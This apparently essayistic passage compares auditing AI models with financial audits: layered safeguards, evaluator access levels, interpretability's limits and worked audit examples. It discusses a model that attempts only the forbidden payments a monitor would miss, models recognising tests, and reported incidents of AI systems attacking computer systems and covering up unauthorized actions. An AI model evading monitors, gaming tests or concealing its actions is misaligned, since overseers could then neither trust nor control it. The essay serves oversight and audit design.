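AI developers can combine safeguards in a similar way. Suppose tests show that a model attempts a forbidden payment in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, and that a separate monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, fewer than one task in a million will end in a forbidden payment. About 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to support each rate at 95% confidence. But a model that understood the monitor might attempt only the payments the monitor was likely to miss, and the rate of forbidden payments could then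 be close to 1 in 1,000 tasks.

Less serious incidents can provide part of the missing record. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators can learn from such cases if someone recorded what the model did. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

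### Would looking inside help?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which allows only testing from the outside, from three kinds of deeper access.

| Access | What the evaluator can use | Nearest equivalent in a financial audit |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Outside testing of a secret valuation model |
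| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | A specialist's partial workings |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Full access to the model, with permission to alter it |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | The company's records of how it built and checked the model |

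Black-box tests can cover only a tiny share of possible inputs, and a developer who knows the tests can fix the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying fault. They also don't show which part of a system produced a result. Suppose an evaluator sends 200 dangerous requests and gets 200 refusals. If a separate filter blocked 180 of them, the model itself may still answer those requests for anyone who steals a copy without the filter. An evaluator with white-box access could test the model alone, and could also train it further, which might reveal dangerous abilities it doesn't normally show.

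In early 2024, outside evaluators of leading models had little more than black-box access. METR's arrangement with Anthropic goes far beyond that, but access still varies by assignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they based their review for METR solely on the company's internal report. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* regards black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about the system itself. A review based only on a developer's report does not meet that minimum.

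In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei argued that developers must learn to see inside their models before the models become too powerful. Behaviour is poor evidence about a model that may be deceiving its testers, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan that could reveal lying, power-seeking and other faults, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. The company had identified over 30 million internal patterns in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion.

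Nanda, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), doubted that interpretability would provide highly reliable safeguards against an AI far more intelligent than people. Researchers can learn something from finding a pattern linked to deception, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Nanda had once thought interpretability a realistic path to such safeguards, but came to think that this argument required tests that don't examine a model's internals to meet a standard that interpretability couldn't meet either. He recommended combining many imperfect methods. For example, evaluators might edit a model's stated reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded it isn't being tested, or question several copies separately and compare their answers.

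Combining methods helps most when they fail in different cases. If outside tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal check independently misses 30%, the two together miss 6%. But the internal check adds nothing if it passes every model that the outside tests pass.

Events since 2025 support parts of both positions. Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of AI deception in real use, but the cover-ups Lindsey reports now provide it. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Both findings make internal checks more necessary.

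But Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change the year before. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on test awareness, in which a simple way of altering the model's internal activity worked better than more complex ones. Partial tools like this can expose particular faults but can't establish that a model has none.

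### The four factors in three uses of AI

The PCAOB declined to treat AI experts as specialists, so its four factors for judging how much evidence a specialist's work needs can apply to AI only by analogy. The factors still separate easy cases from hard ones.

| Factor | Extracting lease terms | Estimating credit losses | A developer's claim that a model is safe to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of material misstatement | Low for most leases | High | High, and one failure could be catastrophic |
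| Significance of the model's work | Moderate, because the contracts are available | High, because the allowance depends on it | Very high, because the claim is about the model itself |
| Knowledge, skill and ability | Auditors can measure it in days | Uncertain until borrowers repay or default | Hard to measure if the model recognises tests |
| Company's ability to influence the result | Some, through the contracts and instructions it supplies | Considerable, through its choice of data, instructions and version | Very great, because it trains the model and may control the evaluator's access |

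Checking a model's results against the source documents is enough for most leases. Suppose a retailer uses a model to read 4,000 leases, and the resulting liabilities average £50,000 each, or £200 million in total. The auditor checks the results for a random sample of 300 leases and finds no errors, so the error rate is probably below 1%, or 40 leases. If each of those was overstated by £50,000, the total error would be £2 million, which is below the £5 million the auditor has set as materiality.

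An understatement could be larger, because a lease recorded at £50,000 might be worth £500,000. The auditor should therefore read the largest leases and compare each liability with the rent the company pays. The rent payments would also reveal any leases missing from the files. The auditor can make these checks without an explanation of how the model processes the leases.

Comparing a language model's credit-loss predictions with past outcomes, the usual check, can mislead. The training data of a model trained on text from 2025 probably includes reports about the companies that failed in 2009. If a bank gives the model those companies' accounts from 2007, it may seem to predict failures that were already in its training data. Removing the names may not be enough to disguise a well-known company. Casper and colleagues mention this type of contamination as a reason evaluators need information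 about training data, which a bank may not be able to get from its supplier.

The bank could instead test the model on loans whose outcomes became known after its training data ended. But if it has 1,000 such loans and 2% default each year, two years would produce only about 40 defaults, perhaps all from a period of steady growth. Such testing alone would then be too weak to support a large allowance.

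A better approach would be to split the task. The language model could extract each borrower's debts, profits and any broken loan terms, and a simple formula could turn those facts into a probability of default. The auditor could check the extracted facts against the documents and read the formula. The economic forecast would remain uncertain, but no more so than in a conventional model. If the bank preferred the language model's own estimate, it would need evidence that the extra accuracy justified giving up a readable formula.

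A developer's claim that its model is safe needs the most evidence, and it is also the claim the developer can influence most. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. They made minor changes after the company commented but did not change their conclusions. Even a fully independent evaluator couldn't support a claim of a one-in-a-million failure rate by testing a model that might recognise the tests. Internal checks, records of real use and separate safeguards would strengthen the case, but there is no agreed method yet for combining them into a reliable failure rate.

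*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) proposes following accounting by having an independent body write standards for AI developers and auditors check that developers meet them. Accountants set up an international standards committee in 1973. A 2001 reform replaced it with a body independent of the profession, whose standards more than 140 jurisdictions now require. AI auditors could check whether a developer ran the required tests and held back a model that failed them, without explaining how the model works. These audits would be only as good as the tests, and the standard-setters would have to find tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.

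Meanwhile, a developer or its customer can make a narrower claim. Suppose a model only drafts letters, has no access to payments or the internet, and can't send anything until a person approves it. Ordinary software enforces these limits, and an auditor can test that software much as they would test a payroll program. The tests should include attempts by an AI model to get around the limits, given the attacks that Lindsey describes. The auditor would also need to check that the people approving the letters actually read them.
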